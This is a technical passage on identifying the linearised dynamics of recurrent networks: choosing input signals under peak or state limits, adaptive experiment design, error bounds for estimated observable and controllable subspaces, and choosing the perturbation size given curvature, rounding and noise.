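| Runs needed | order σ²r/ε² | order σ²/ε², and at least 4r |
| Total time steps | order σ²r²/ε² | order σ²r/ε² |
| Lower bound on the error | order σ√(r log r / m) | order σ√(log r / m) |

The orders for runs and steps leave out logarithmic factors and apply when σ is much larger than ε. The lower bounds in the last row hold for every estimation method and every set of inputs within the limit, and they match what the two designs achieve up to constants. To prove them, Tu and colleagues construct r systems, each of which responds with strength δ at only one of r evenly spaced frequencies. An experimenter who could estimate the frequency response to well within δ could tell which system produced the data. Fano's inequality, from information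 theory, bounds how reliably anyone can do this from noisy outputs, and the bound depends on how much output energy the permitted inputs can produce. The proof assumes that the experimenter fixes all the inputs before the first run.

An experimenter who can't restart the network can get a similar rate from one long run. Tsiamis and colleagues use a peak-limited input that repeats every M steps and estimate the frequency response at M frequencies. For one input and one output, the error is of order √(M/N), where N is the total number of samples, so the N needed for a given error again grows in proportion to the number of unknowns. If the estimate has to hold at all frequencies, the error falls more slowly, as N^(−1/3).

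The limit also affects how well a controller built from the estimated model performs on the true system. *Finite-Data Performance Guarantees for the Output-Feedback Control of an Unknown System* (Boczar, Matni and Recht, 2019) uses the same input designs and bounds the loss in performance caused by using an estimated model. The bound scales as σ√(r/m) under the energy limit and as σ/√m under the peak limit.

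These bounds are useful for comparing signals but too loose for planning an experiment. Tu and colleagues warn that someone who relied on their constants could collect ten times as much data as needed. They simulate the random error instead, which is easy because its covariance is known in advance.

### A thousand steps against one impulse

An impulse of size a and a 1,000-step random sequence of +a and −a have the same peak, but the sequence gives a smaller error. With the impulse, each coefficient has a standard error of σ/a. With the sequence, each diagonal entry of ZᵀZ is 1,000a² if the recording continues until the response to the last input has died out, so the standard error is about σ/(a√1000), or about 32 times smaller. Chance overlaps between the delayed copies of the input raise this error by about 3% when r is 60.

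At equal energy, the binary sequence's amplitude must drop to a/√1000. This raises its standard error to about σ/a, roughly the same as the other signal's.

The factor of 32 overstates the binary sequence's advantage, because it compares 1,000 steps of disturbance with one. If the response dies out within 60 steps, the experimenter can send 16 well-separated impulses in about the same time and average the responses, which divides the standard error by four. The binary sequence is then better by a factor of about eight, or √60. This agrees with the theorems, in which the saving under a peak limit is a factor of r in time steps and hence √r in standard error.

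### Which limit applies to a network?

The case for a peak limit has three premises. The first is that the experimenter needs the response to stay linear, and that linearity depends on how far each unit is from its baseline at a given moment. This is true of a tanh unit because its slope depends only on its current pre-activation. A thousand small disturbances don't make its response less linear than one of them does, provided that their effects don't add up.

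The second premise is that the total energy of the disturbance does not need to be limited. An engineer testing a motor may have to limit it to avoid heat or wear, but a simulated network has neither. Computing time increases with the length of the run, regardless of the signal's amplitude.

The third premise, that limiting the input's peak also limits how far the units move, is false for a network with slow modes. In a single mode h′ = 0.9h + u, an impulse of size a moves the state by a, and the state then decays. White noise with standard deviation s gives the state a standard deviation of s/√(1 − 0.81), about 2.3s. Among inputs with peak a, a constant input moves the state farthest, to a/(1 − 0.9) = 10a. A long run of equal signs in a binary sequence comes close to this.

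The experimenter must therefore limit the state, which changes the ranking. The table below gives approximate standard errors for this mode when its state must stay within ±x during a run of about 1,000 steps. The output is the state plus noise, and the experimenter estimates 60 coefficients.

| Signal | Largest input | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| one impulse | x | σ/x |
| 16 impulses, 60 steps apart | x | 0.25σ/x |
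| binary sequence that can't break the limit | 0.1x | 0.32σ/x |
| binary sequence scaled to its typical highest state | 0.15x | 0.21σ/x |
| input shaped to make the state a binary sequence | 1.9x | 0.07σ/x |

A binary sequence that must respect the limit in every case is worse than repeated impulses. For a mode of 0.99, its amplitude would have to fall to 0.01x, and its standard error would be more than three times that of one impulse. The fourth row uses a looser requirement. Over 1,000 steps, the state typically peaks at six to seven times the input's amplitude, and the experimenter can discard a sequence that goes higher. Under this requirement, the binary sequence is slightly better than repeated impulses.

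The signal in the last row is much better than both. To construct it, the experimenter chooses a random sequence s(t) of +x and −x for the state, then computes the input that produces it, u(t) = s(t+1) − 0.9s(t). This keeps the state's magnitude at the limit. The input reaches 1.9x, so a limit on the input's peak would have excluded part of the best signal.

One input generally can't hold several units at the limit at once. A constant input a takes the linearised four-unit network to the state (4a, 2a, 5a, 0), so h3 moves furthest. However, h3 restricts the amplitude only if the experimenter wants to analyse the recorded hidden state. If the experiment records only the output, h3 can saturate harmlessly, and h1 limits the amplitude instead.

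A peak limit on the input is a fair approximation for a network with only fast modes. For a network with slow modes, it is better to compare signals by the largest state they produce. This criterion is somewhat too strict for random signals, because a briefly large state distorts only a few of the thousand equations in the least-squares fit.

### When the choice doesn't matter

All of these comparisons concern error caused by noise. If σ is zero, every input for which ZᵀZ is invertible gives the exact coefficients of a linear system, so the shortest experiment is best. Under the theorems, the shorter experiment is also better when σ is very small compared with ε, because a single impulse run meets the conditions for the energy limit while the sine-cosine design still requires 4r runs. For r = 60, the impulse run takes 120 steps and the sine-cosine design takes 28,800.

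A deterministic network in single precision is close to this case. If a tanh unit has a baseline activation of 0.5, adding 0.01 to its pre-activation changes its activation by about 0.0075. Rounding contributes an error of at most 3 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.0004% of that change, while curvature contributes about 0.5%, over a thousand times as much. A signal that reduced the effect of rounding by a factor of 32 would therefore leave the total error almost unchanged.

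Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, warn that some classical results of linear identification no longer hold when structural model errors outweigh the noise. They advise designing the experiment to cover the range in which the model will be used. For a nearly noise-free network, this means choosing a signal for its effect on curvature and for the states it drives the network into, since variance is a minor concern.

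Variance matters again if the network samples tokens or uses dropout with a seed the experimenter can't fix, or if it rounds coarsely. Noise in the input is especially harmful because the network amplifies it. Tu and colleagues show that their upper bounds still hold when σ² is replaced by σ² + σᵤ²G², where σᵤ² is the variance of the input noise and G is the largest value of the frequency response. In the four-unit network G is 4, so input noise counts sixteen times as much as output noise of the same variance.

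### Adaptive design

To construct the shaped input, the experimenter must already know that the mode decays at 0.9, which is one of the things the experiment is meant to measure. The same circularity arises when the experimenter estimates A from recorded hidden states, because the states then replace the inputs in Z, and their response to an input depends on A.

Adaptive design deals with this by alternating between estimation and input design. Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2020), in *Active Learning for Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, analyse a stable linear system with a known B, noise in the state and a limit on the input's average power. The error in A depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of h(t)h(t)ᵀ over the run, which measures how much the state has moved in its least excited direction. They therefore look for the input that makes this eigenvalue as large as possible,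 a criterion known as E-optimality. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Drive the system with random noise for 100 steps and estimate A by least squares.
2. Compute the periodic input that would be best if the estimate were correct.
3. Apply this input with half of the permitted power, and use the other half for random noise in case the estimate is wrong.
4. Estimate A again from all the data and return to step 2, with three times as many steps and a period twice as long.

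They prove that as the permitted probability of failure tends to zero, the number of samples this takes is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method. They also bound the error after a finite number of steps. Random noise can't match this rate in general, even with the best covariance. In their example, which has d equal modes of 1 − 1/d, each with its own input, noise needs on the order of d times as many samples.

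In the 0.9 mode, a very slow sine wave produces nearly 100 times its own power in the state, while white noise produces only 5.3 times its own, so the sine wave needs about 19 times fewer samples. This advantage comes from the input accumulating in the state, which an experimenter has to avoid in a tanh network. If both signals have to keep the state within the same limits for 1,000 steps, the advantage falls to a factor of about four. The theorems assume a power limit, so applying the algorithm to a network without changing the constraint might well drive the network out of its linear range.

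*Online design of experiments by active learning for nonlinear system identification* (2025) describes a method that starts with random inputs, fits a nonlinear model, and then chooses each new input by an optimisation that can penalise outputs outside set bounds. If the experimenter treats the recorded hidden units as outputs, the same penalty can keep the state within its limits.

Other methods do not rely on a single estimate. Wagenmaker and Jamieson cite earlier work that optimises for the worst case over a range of possible systems. *A case study in ensemble optimal control for Bayesian input design* (2025) uses the average cost over a prior distribution of the unknown parameters, and so designs one input for a whole family of systems. The computation is hard even for a single system, because the design problem has local optima. For ARX models, which predict the next output from past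 outputs and inputs, *Hidden Convexity in Active Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm that needs less computation and has an error bound for finite samples.

Adaptive design may not be worth this effort. Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, study how much it can help when the experimenter records the full state and has a finite list of candidate systems, one of which is correct. In one example with a single input, two candidates differ in one weight, and random noise is already optimal. They then add d more inputs that drive only modes the experimenter already knows. Random noise puts most of its power into these added inputs, and the part of the bound that depends on the input becomes d + 1 times smaller than with the best input.

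Their simulations show the same contrast. Adaptive inputs identified the right system much faster than random ones when the four candidates differed in a few specific weights. The gap was much smaller when they replaced the three incorrect candidates with 20 randomly generated ones. In both cases the best version of their algorithm added no random noise to the designed input. Wagenmaker and Jamieson also found the added noise unnecessary in practice, although their proof uses it.

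A trained network with 512 input channels, of which only a few drive the modes of interest, resembles the example with d extra inputs. A short random experiment could find those few channels, and later runs could concentrate on them. Optimising the signal helps less in a network with one input, because only its timing and frequencies can be changed. The theorems don't cover a moving baseline, where the best input would depend on a different unknown A(t) at every step.

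## Weakly excited directions and errors in the estimated subspace

A signal can satisfy the rank condition for persistency of excitation and still give a useless estimate, because even a very weakly excited direction adds to the rank. Coulson, van Waarde and Dörfler (2022), in *Robust Fundamental Lemma for Data-driven Control*, point out that a small amount of noise may be enough to give a data matrix full rank, which hides the true dimension.

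### The smallest singular value of the input

The singular values of the input's depth-k Hankel matrix measure how much of each pattern of k consecutive inputs the signal contains. If the smallest one is zero, the signal does not have order k. If it is tiny, some pattern hardly ever occurs, and noise hides the network's response to it. In a least-squares estimate of k Markov parameters, the standard error of the worst-determined combination of parameters is exactly the standard deviation of the noise divided by the smallest singular value.

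Two signals of order 5 can have very different smallest singular values, even if each consists of a constant with a fifth of the power and two sine waves with two fifths each. If the sine waves have periods of 5 and 2.5 steps, all five singular values are equal over whole periods, which is the best possible case. If they instead have frequencies of 0.1 and 0.2 radians per step (periods of about 63 and 31 steps), the smallest singular value is about 65,000 times smaller than in the first case, for long recordings of the same length. Over five steps, this slower signal is almost a straight line with a slight bend, so it contains almost nothing of a pattern such as 1, −4, 6, −4, 1.

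Narrow-band signals have the same weakness. As k grows, the smallest squared singular value per sample approaches the minimum of the signal's power spectrum, which is tiny if the signal has almost no power in some band of frequencies.

Coulson and colleagues measure excitation by the smallest singular value of the input Hankel matrix. If the matrix is deep enough and this value is large enough, they guarantee lower bounds on the singular values of the matrix of recorded inputs and outputs. *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications* (2022) replaces this single number with a matrix, which lets the experimenter demand more excitation in some directions than in others.

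### When future inputs predict the state

Chiuso and Picci identify two causes of ill-conditioning: correlation between future inputs and the current state, and an input with almost no power in some frequency bands.

They measure the correlation with principal angles, which describe how close two subspaces are. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The remaining angles come from repeating the search among directions orthogonal to those already found. Here one subspace contains all combinations of the state variables over time and the other all combinations of the future inputs, so the cosine of each angle is a correlation. If ρ is the largest of these correlations, accounting for the future inputs leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance in the worst state direction. The accuracy of A and C depends on this remaining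 variance.

For example, suppose a mode h′ = 0.9h + u receives a slowly varying random input, where each value is 0.99 times the previous one plus fresh noise. The correlation between the state and the future inputs is 0.95, so removing the part of the state that those inputs predict linearly leaves only about 10% of its variance. The error in the estimated decay rate is about three times as large as it would be with a white-noise input that produced the same state variance.

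N4SID computes B from the terms that describe the effect of the inputs, and the two causes multiply in their effect on these terms. The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, and it limits how much the matrix can amplify relative errors. Chiuso and Picci bound the condition number of this part of the problem by that of the future inputs' covariance matrix, divided by a factor like 1 − ρ². White noise reduces the covariance matrix's condition number to one, its minimum, but the bound is still large if the other factor is small.

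Changing the algorithm may not help. Chiuso and Picci prove that two common variants, robust N4SID and PO-MOESP, give identical estimates of A and C from the same finite recording. They also show that the conditioning of N4SID worsens as the window of future inputs lengthens. Engineers who have to identify a plant during normal operation can do little about its input, but an experimenter with a trained network can add white noise to the baseline input instead of relying on the slow variation of ordinary task inputs.

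### How far the estimated subspace can turn

Suppose M is the exact matrix whose leading singular vectors span the subspace of interest, and the experiment gives M + E. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the singular values of M, and ‖E‖ the largest singular value of the error. Wedin's theorem, from 1972, limits the largest principal angle θ between the true and estimated r-dimensional subspaces. One form of it is

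sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (sᵣ − sᵣ₊₁ − ‖E‖),

provided that ‖E‖ is smaller than the gap sᵣ − sᵣ₊₁. For small errors, the angle is therefore at most about the data error divided by the gap. The reason is already visible in a 2×2 matrix with s₁ and s₂ on its diagonal. Adding a small ε to both off-diagonal entries turns its singular vectors by about ε/(s₁ − s₂). If s₁ and s₂ are equal, even the smallest ε turns them by 45°.

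The four-unit network shows how small a gap can be. Displace h2, h3 and h4 one at a time and leave h1 alone, so that h1's own contribution is absent. The output does not change at the moment of the displacement. One and two steps later it changes as follows:

```
              h2     h3    h4
one step     0.20    0    0.10
two steps    0.28    0    0.16
```

The singular values of this matrix are about 0.39 and 0.010. The observable directions form the plane of h2 and h4, but the two units are hard to tell apart from the outputs because their decay rates, 0.5 and 0.7, produce similar responses over three recorded steps. If h2 rises by 0.48 while h4 falls by 0.88, their effects almost cancel, and the output changes by less than 0.009.

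Suppose that errors in the recording make h3 appear to affect the output. In the worst case, an error of 0.001 tilts the estimated plane by 5.6° towards h3, while Wedin's bound allows 6.2°. An error of 0.01 can tilt it by 44°, and the bound is then too loose to be useful. The same error turns the strong direction, in which h2 and h4 rise together, by only about 1.5°.

A longer recording separates the two decay rates:

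| Steps recorded | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.072 |
| no limit | 1.09 | 0.098 |

Recording ten steps instead of three makes the smaller singular value seven times larger. If the noise in each output is independent, its overall size grows only roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so the estimate improves considerably. After about 20 steps the response has nearly died out, and further recording adds mostly noise.

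### How much data the guarantees require

Oymak and Ozay estimate T Markov parameters from N equations with an error that falls roughly as √(Tm/N), where m is the number of inputs. For stable systems without process noise, they also prove that a number of samples proportional to Tm + p, where p is the number of outputs, is enough to estimate the infinite Hankel matrix to a given accuracy, apart from logarithmic factors. T has to grow with the time the slowest mode takes to decay, but the number of states does not appear in the formula. A network with 4,000 units may therefore require no more data than a network with four to learn its input-output behaviour.

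Recovering subspaces from the Hankel matrix is harder. Oymak and Ozay's guarantee applies only if the error in the Hankel matrix is at most a quarter of the smallest nonzero singular value of that matrix without its last block of columns. Since the error falls as 1/√N, a singular value ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many samples before the guarantee applies. Once it applies, their bound on the error in the observability and controllability matrices is proportional to the square root of the Hankel error. The bound therefore falls only as N^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

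Later work has improved this rate. In *Finite Sample Analysis of Open-loop Subspace Identification Methods*, He, Ziemann and colleagues (2025) obtain bounds that fall as 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors, for MOESP and canonical variate type methods with white-noise input. These bounds too require the error in the weighted data matrix to be at most a quarter of the smallest singular value kept. Tsiamis and Pappas (2019) had already proved a similar rate in *Finite Sample Analysis of Stochastic System Identification* for systems excited only by noise. In such systems, more noise moves the state further but also makes the regression less accurate.

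### Many states and few outputs

The smallest singular values can shrink extremely fast as the states outnumber the inputs or outputs. Sun, Li and Mo (2023), in *Finite Sample Analysis of MIMO Systems Identification*, study systems whose n eigenvalues are real and distinct. If each state variable is a single decaying mode, the condition number of an observability matrix that covers K steps is at least

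¼ exp( (π²/4) · ⌊(n−1)/(2p)⌋ / log(2pK) ),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 4,096 states and 4,096 steps, this lower bound is about 9 with 100 outputs, 5 × 10¹⁸ with ten outputs, and more than 10²⁴² with one. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so with ten outputs the weakest directions are lost to rounding even without any other noise.

The same formula with m in place of p applies to the controllability matrix. The larger of the two ratios, n/m or n/p, limits the smallest nonzero singular value of the Hankel matrix. Sun and colleagues conclude that the sample size required by the guarantee for Ho–Kalman grows faster than any polynomial in the larger ratio. They conclude the same for MOESP, with n/p as the ratio.

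Poor guarantees for two algorithms don't rule out a better one, so Sun and colleagues turn to the Cramér–Rao bound, which limits the accuracy of every unbiased estimate. They assume that the experimenter already knows B and C and only has to estimate the eigenvalues. The required amount of data still grows faster than any polynomial, but in n/(mp) rather than n/p. For a network with 4,096 states, 512 inputs and ten outputs, n/p is about 410, so the two algorithms are badly conditioned, but n/(mp) is only 0.8, so the bound allows for a better method. With one input and one output, n/(mp) is 4,096 and the bound doesn't allow for one, at least if the eigenvalues are real.

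Even small systems can be difficult to identify. Sun and colleagues simulated heat spreading through a plate with four heat sources and one sensor, a problem that reduces to a three-state system. After 10,000 runs, both algorithms still had errors above 0.3 in the eigenvalues, whose magnitudes are all at most 0.85. Their lower bound on the amount of data needed is much smaller for one long run than for many short ones, which suggests that longer runs may be better when the total number of steps is fixed.

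Individual eigenvalues are a poor target for estimation. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Finite Sample Analysis of System Poles for Ho-Kalman Algorithm*, guarantee that the eigenvalue error falls at least as fast as N^(−1/(2n)). For n = 50 states, halving this bound would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as much data. The actual error may fall much faster, because the bound also covers nearly equal eigenvalues, which a small change in A can move a long way. The subspace for a group of nearly equal eigenvalues can be well determined even when the individual eigenvalues are not.

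These results are too pessimistic for some recurrent networks, because trained weight matrices often have complex eigenvalues. For example, a ring of n units, each copying its neighbour at every step, has eigenvalues spread around the unit circle. Reading one unit for n steps reveals the whole state, and the condition number is one. The results are more relevant to networks that store information in many slowly decaying modes with similar rates.

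An experimenter who records only a few outputs from a network with thousands of units cannot realistically expect to recover the complete observable subspace. They can expect to find the strongest directions, perhaps a few dozen, and should treat the rest as undetermined, not as unobservable. Recording hidden units adds outputs and so improves the conditioning of this estimate, but it does not help with a weakly driven controllable subspace. If one input drives a thousand slow modes, the columns B, AB, A²B, … are nearly parallel no matter how many units the experimenter records.

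### Choosing the dimension

An error E changes each singular value by at most ‖E‖. If the true matrix has rank r, every measured singular value after the r-th is at most ‖E‖, so any value above ‖E‖ is evidence of a real direction. The experimenter can estimate ‖E‖ in a noisy network by running the same experiment twice. The difference between the two measured matrices contains only noise, and its largest singular value is about √2 times the typical ‖E‖. In a deterministic network this difference is zero, so the experimenter needs to change the signal's sign or size to see the error from curvature.

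A good cutoff needs a gap between singular values that is larger than the error, even when all the values kept are above the noise. Suppose the singular values are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.01, and the error is 0.02. By Wedin's bound, keeping two or four directions gives a subspace within about 5 or 6 degrees of the correct one. Keeping three is a mistake, because the gap between the third and fourth values is smaller than the error, so the estimated third direction could be almost any mixture of the true third and fourth. If the values fall smoothly with no gap, it is more honest to report several dimensions and what each leaves out than to defend one cutoff.

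The singular values also depend on how each hidden unit is scaled. Doubling the scale of one unit makes it look more active and may change which directions are kept in the estimated subspace. Experimenters who normalise hidden units therefore need to use the same scaling in every estimate they compare.

### Testing the result

A simple test is to repeat the experiment with a different signal and calculate the principal angles between the two estimated subspaces. If the columns of V₁ and V₂ are orthonormal bases of these subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of V₁ᵀV₂. In the example above, errors of +0.01 and −0.01 in h3's apparent effect would give two planes that share the strong direction but differ by 89° in the other, so the experimenter would learn that only one direction is reliable.

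The angles between two estimated subspaces need to be compared with those expected by chance. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional state space are nearly orthogonal, with a smallest angle of about 77°, so several small angles would be strong evidence of agreement. In the four-unit network, any two three-dimensional subspaces share at least a plane, so two of the three angles are always zero. Comparing repetitions also can't reveal an error that both contain. Using an impulse and a random sequence is a better check than using two random sequences of the same size, because curvature affects the two estimates differently.

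If gradients are available, exact Jacobian products are a stricter test. For a direction v outside the estimated observable subspace, automatic differentiation gives the output changes Cv, CAv, CA²v and so on, which should all be close to zero. Testing a few random directions is not enough in a large network, because a random direction in 4,000 dimensions contains very little of any single missed one. A better procedure searches for the worst case:

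1. Start with a random direction outside the estimated subspace and compute its effect on the outputs.
2. Send those output changes back through the network with a backward pass, which gives a new direction in the hidden state.
3. Remove the part of this direction that lies inside the estimated subspace, rescale the rest to length one, and repeat.

This procedure is power iteration, and it normally converges to the direction outside the estimated subspace that affects the output most. For the controllable subspace, the experimenter starts with a random input sequence, computes the hidden state it produces, removes the part inside the estimate, and sends the remainder back to the inputs.

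Held-out interventions test the estimate without gradients. For the observable subspace, the experimenter displaces the hidden state by equal amounts along new directions, some inside the estimate and some outside. The model should predict the outputs for displacements inside the estimate, and displacements outside it should have almost no effect on the output. These displacements need to be small, since a large one can affect the output through curvature even if its direction is unobservable in the linearised network. For the controllable subspace, the experimenter applies new input signals and measures how much of the hidden-state response falls outside the estimate. They can also calculate an input that should move the state along a chosen direction inside the estimate and check that it does.

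The held-out recording should run longer than the one used for the estimate. An experimenter who recorded three steps of the four-unit network might reasonably discard the direction that raises h2 by 0.48 and lowers h4 by 0.88, because it changed the output by less than 0.009. After eight steps, the same displacement changes the output by 0.061.

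## Choosing the amplitude

The best amplitude is small enough that the response stays proportional to the perturbation, but large enough that rounding or sampling noise doesn't hide the response. It depends on the network, the number format and the direction of the perturbation.

### Curvature limits how large a disturbance can be

Let f(ε) be one recorded value, such as the output at some later step, after a disturbance of size ε in a fixed direction. By Taylor's theorem,

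f(ε) = f(0) + f′ε + f″ε²/2 + f‴ε³/6 + …,

where f′, f″ and f‴ are the derivatives at the baseline. The experimenter wants f′. The one-sided estimate (f(ε) − f(0))/ε has an error of about f″ε/2. The two-sided estimate uses one run with +ε and another with −ε:

(f(ε) − f(−ε)) / 2ε = f′ + f‴ε²/6 + …

The subtraction cancels f″ and all the other even terms, so the error shrinks with the square of ε.

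A tanh unit with activation h has slope 1 − h². For a disturbance ε, the one-sided error relative to that slope is about |h|ε, and the two-sided error is about |1 − 3h²|ε²/3. At h = 0, the two-sided error is about ε²/3, which is 0.3% for ε = 0.1 and 3% for ε = 0.3.

Averaging the slopes from a positive and a negative pulse greatly improves the estimate when the units rest away from zero. For example, if the input to the four-unit network is held at 1, h2 rests at 0.895. An extra pulse of +0.1 then gives a slope 8.5% too low and a pulse of −0.1 gives one 9.5% too high, but their average is only 0.5% too high. Averaging doesn't help when the units rest at zero, because tanh has no even terms there.

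This cancellation is only partial in empirical Gramians, because they multiply responses together before averaging over signs. Suppose the responses to +ε and −ε are εa + ε²b and −εa + ε²b, where a and b are vectors. The average product, divided by ε², is aaᵀ + ε²bbᵀ. The second term adds a direction, b, that no infinitesimal disturbance produces. Taking half the difference between the two responses before multiplying removes this term.

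### Rounding limits how small it can be

If rounding changes each recorded value by at most η, it can change the difference between the two runs by up to 2η. The rounding error is therefore at most η/ε for the two-sided estimate and 2η/ε for the one-sided estimate.

The size of η depends on the number format. A format's unit roundoff is the largest relative error in rounding a single number. Higham (2018), in *Half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16*, gives it as 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers, 4.88 × 10⁻⁴ for the 16-bit format fp16, and 3.91 × 10⁻³ for bfloat16, which Google designed for neural networks. Bfloat16 covers nearly the same range as the 32-bit format but has only about three decimal digits of precision (Higham, 2020, *What is bfloat16 arithmetic*). Between 0.5 and 1 its numbers are 0.0039 apart, so a disturbance that should move an activation from 0.7 to 0.701 will often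 leave the stored value unchanged.

Rounding also alters the disturbance. If the experimenter adds 0.18 to a stored input of 0.7, the new stored value may be off by up to 0.002, which is 1% of the disturbance. Dividing the response by the difference between the stored inputs, rather than the intended 0.18, removes this error.

### The best compromise

Let M be the largest size of f‴ near the baseline. The total error of the two-sided estimate is then at most

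Mε²/6 + η/ε.

Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives Mε/3 = η/ε², so the best amplitude is

ε = (3η/M)^(1/3).

At this amplitude, rounding accounts for two thirds of the error and curvature for one third. The error of the one-sided estimate is at most M₂ε/2 + 2η/ε, where M₂ is the maximum of |f″|. This bound is smallest at ε = 2√(η/M₂), where it equals 2√(ηM₂).

For a single tanh unit, M is 2 and M₂ is about 0.77. When the recorded values are of order one, η is roughly the unit roundoff, and the formulas give the following.

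| Format | Best one-sided ε | Error | Best two-sided ε | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.0045 | 0.00002 |
| fp16 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| bfloat16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The slope is at most one, so in bfloat16 an experimenter can expect an error of about 3% from a pair of runs and 11% or more from a single run and a baseline.

These figures apply when a disturbance reaches the unit at its original size. If the network amplifies it by a factor s on the way, the unit receives sε, so the best ε is s times smaller. It is therefore easier to treat 0.0045 and 0.18 as target sizes for the largest change in any unit's pre-activation.

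The two-sided figures are also somewhat conservative, because they combine the curvature of a unit at zero with the rounding error of a value near one. Floating-point numbers are much closer together near zero than near one. In the four-unit network with zero input, every stored value is a small response, so its rounding error shrinks along with ε. A pulse of 10⁻⁶ would work well there, but badly in a network with ordinary biases and activations, where the response is a small difference between large numbers.

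More elaborate formulas reduce the error further, but not by much when rounding is coarse. One uses four runs, at ±ε and ±2ε, to cancel the f‴ term as well. For a tanh unit at zero, it reduces the error from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic, but only from 3.3% to 2.4% in bfloat16.

Rerunning the network in a more precise format, if the experimenter can do so, usually helps more. Every bfloat16 weight is also a 32-bit floating-point number, so the weights convert without error. The activations will differ slightly from those of the deployed network because they are no longer rounded to bfloat16.

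Another option is the complex step, which avoids the subtraction that exposes the rounding error. It adds an imaginary disturbance iε and divides the imaginary part of the result by ε. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) credits the method to Squire and Trapp. For a tanh unit the imaginary part is ε(1 − h²), apart from terms in ε³, so ε can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰ even in 32-bit arithmetic. But the method requires code that runs the whole network on complex numbers, and someone who has such code can usually use automatic differentiation too.

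### Estimating the curvature and the noise

In practice the experimenter knows neither M nor η exactly. Moré and Wild (2010), in *Estimating Derivatives of Noisy Simulations*, treat the errors in computed function values as independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, and minimise the expected squared error of the derivative estimate. The best one-sided step is then 8^(1/4)√(σ/M₂), with a factor of about 1.68 instead of 2. The two-sided formula stays the same, with σ in place of η. The error of the derivative estimate is of order √σ for one-sided differences and σ^(2/3) for two-sided ones. Moré and Wild prove that no other step size gives a much smaller error if the derivative in the error term (f″ or f‴) is nearly constant over the step.

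Rounding in a deterministic network is not random, so the assumption of independence is doubtful. Moré and Wild tested it on a program that computes t² by taking thirty square roots and then squaring repeatedly. The result was always slightly too low, and the errors at neighbouring points were clearly related. Their step size still came close to the best one. A common rule of thumb, the square root of the machine precision, gave a step of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which was too small to change the computed function, so the estimated derivative was zero.

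A rough guess at the noise and curvature is enough. For one-sided differences, Moré and Wild show that misjudging the ratio of noise to curvature by a factor of 100 loses about one decimal digit of accuracy. They recommend erring towards a larger step, because the error then varies less from one trial to the next. This advice doesn't apply to two-sided differences, because their curvature error grows with the square of the step. An amplitude ten times too large multiplies the error bound by 33, compared with 7 for one ten times too small.

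*Estimating Computational Noise* (Moré and Wild, 2010) presents ECnoise, an algorithm for measuring the noise level of a function. It evaluates the function at six to eight closely spaced points and takes repeated differences of the values, which removes the smooth part of the function and leaves the noise. In a network, each evaluation would be a run with a slightly different, tiny perturbation.

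Shi and colleagues avoid estimating M. For two-sided differences they compute

r = |f(3ε) − 3f(ε) + 3f(−ε) − f(−3ε)| / 8η.

The ratio r compares the estimates at ε and 3ε. The first derivative cancels, so r is roughly the size of f‴ε³/η, and noise can change it by at most one. At the best amplitude, r is 3. The search increases ε if r is below 1.5 and reduces it if r is above 6. Once it has found a value that is too small and one that is too large, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between them.

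For a tanh unit at zero with η = 0.0039, amplitudes of 0.06, 0.18 and 0.54 give ratios of about 0.1, 2.6 and 35 before noise, so the search would stop at 0.18. If f‴ is nearly zero, as in a linear layer, the ratio stays too small to stop the search, and ε keeps increasing until the limit of 20 iterations. This is harmless in a truly linear layer, because a larger perturbation only reduces the effect of noise. Overestimating η makes the chosen amplitude too large, while underestimating it can prevent the search from ending.

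The search is safer than a formula based on derivatives at the baseline. Shi and colleagues test the function (eᵗ − 1)² at t = −8, where it is almost flat, but it rises steeply after t = 0. A step based on the local derivative would be enormous. A saturated unit causes the same problem. At a pre-activation of 4, the slope of tanh is 0.0013 and f‴ is also tiny, so in bfloat16 the formula gives ε = 1.3. A perturbation of this size moves the unit partly out of saturation, and the estimated slope is 0.0034. The search would reject this ε because r is about 28. But no amplitude works well here, because one small enough to avoid the curvature leaves a rounding error larger than the slope.

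### Noise from sampling

Some networks produce different outputs when run twice. Suppose that the noise in each recorded value has standard deviation σ, and the experimenter makes N independent runs with +ε and N with −ε. Averaging reduces the noise in each mean to σ/√N. Moré and Wild's formula then gives

ε = (3σ/(M√N))^(1/3).

With M = 2, σ = 0.1 and N = 100, the best ε is about 0.25 and the root-mean-square error is about 0.035. For a unit with slope one, this is an error of about 3.5% after 200 runs in a single direction.

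The error falls only as N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many runs. Reducing it from 3.5% to 0.35% takes a thousand times as many, with ε lowered from 0.25 to 0.08. If ε stays at 0.25, the noise falls faster, as N^(−1/2), but the curvature error stays at about 2% however many runs the experimenter averages.

### Sharing random seeds

If the experimenter can fix the random seed, they can give the +ε and −ε runs the same noise. The variance of the difference between two runs is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their noise. A correlation of 0.99 therefore reduces the variance as much as a hundredfold increase in the number of independent runs.

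The gain is larger still if the output is a smooth function of ε for each seed. The difference between the two runs then shrinks in proportion to ε, so dividing it by 2ε doesn't amplify any noise. Only the variation in slope between seeds remains, so the sampling error no longer depends on ε and falls as N^(−1/2). The experimenter can then use an amplitude as small as rounding error allows.

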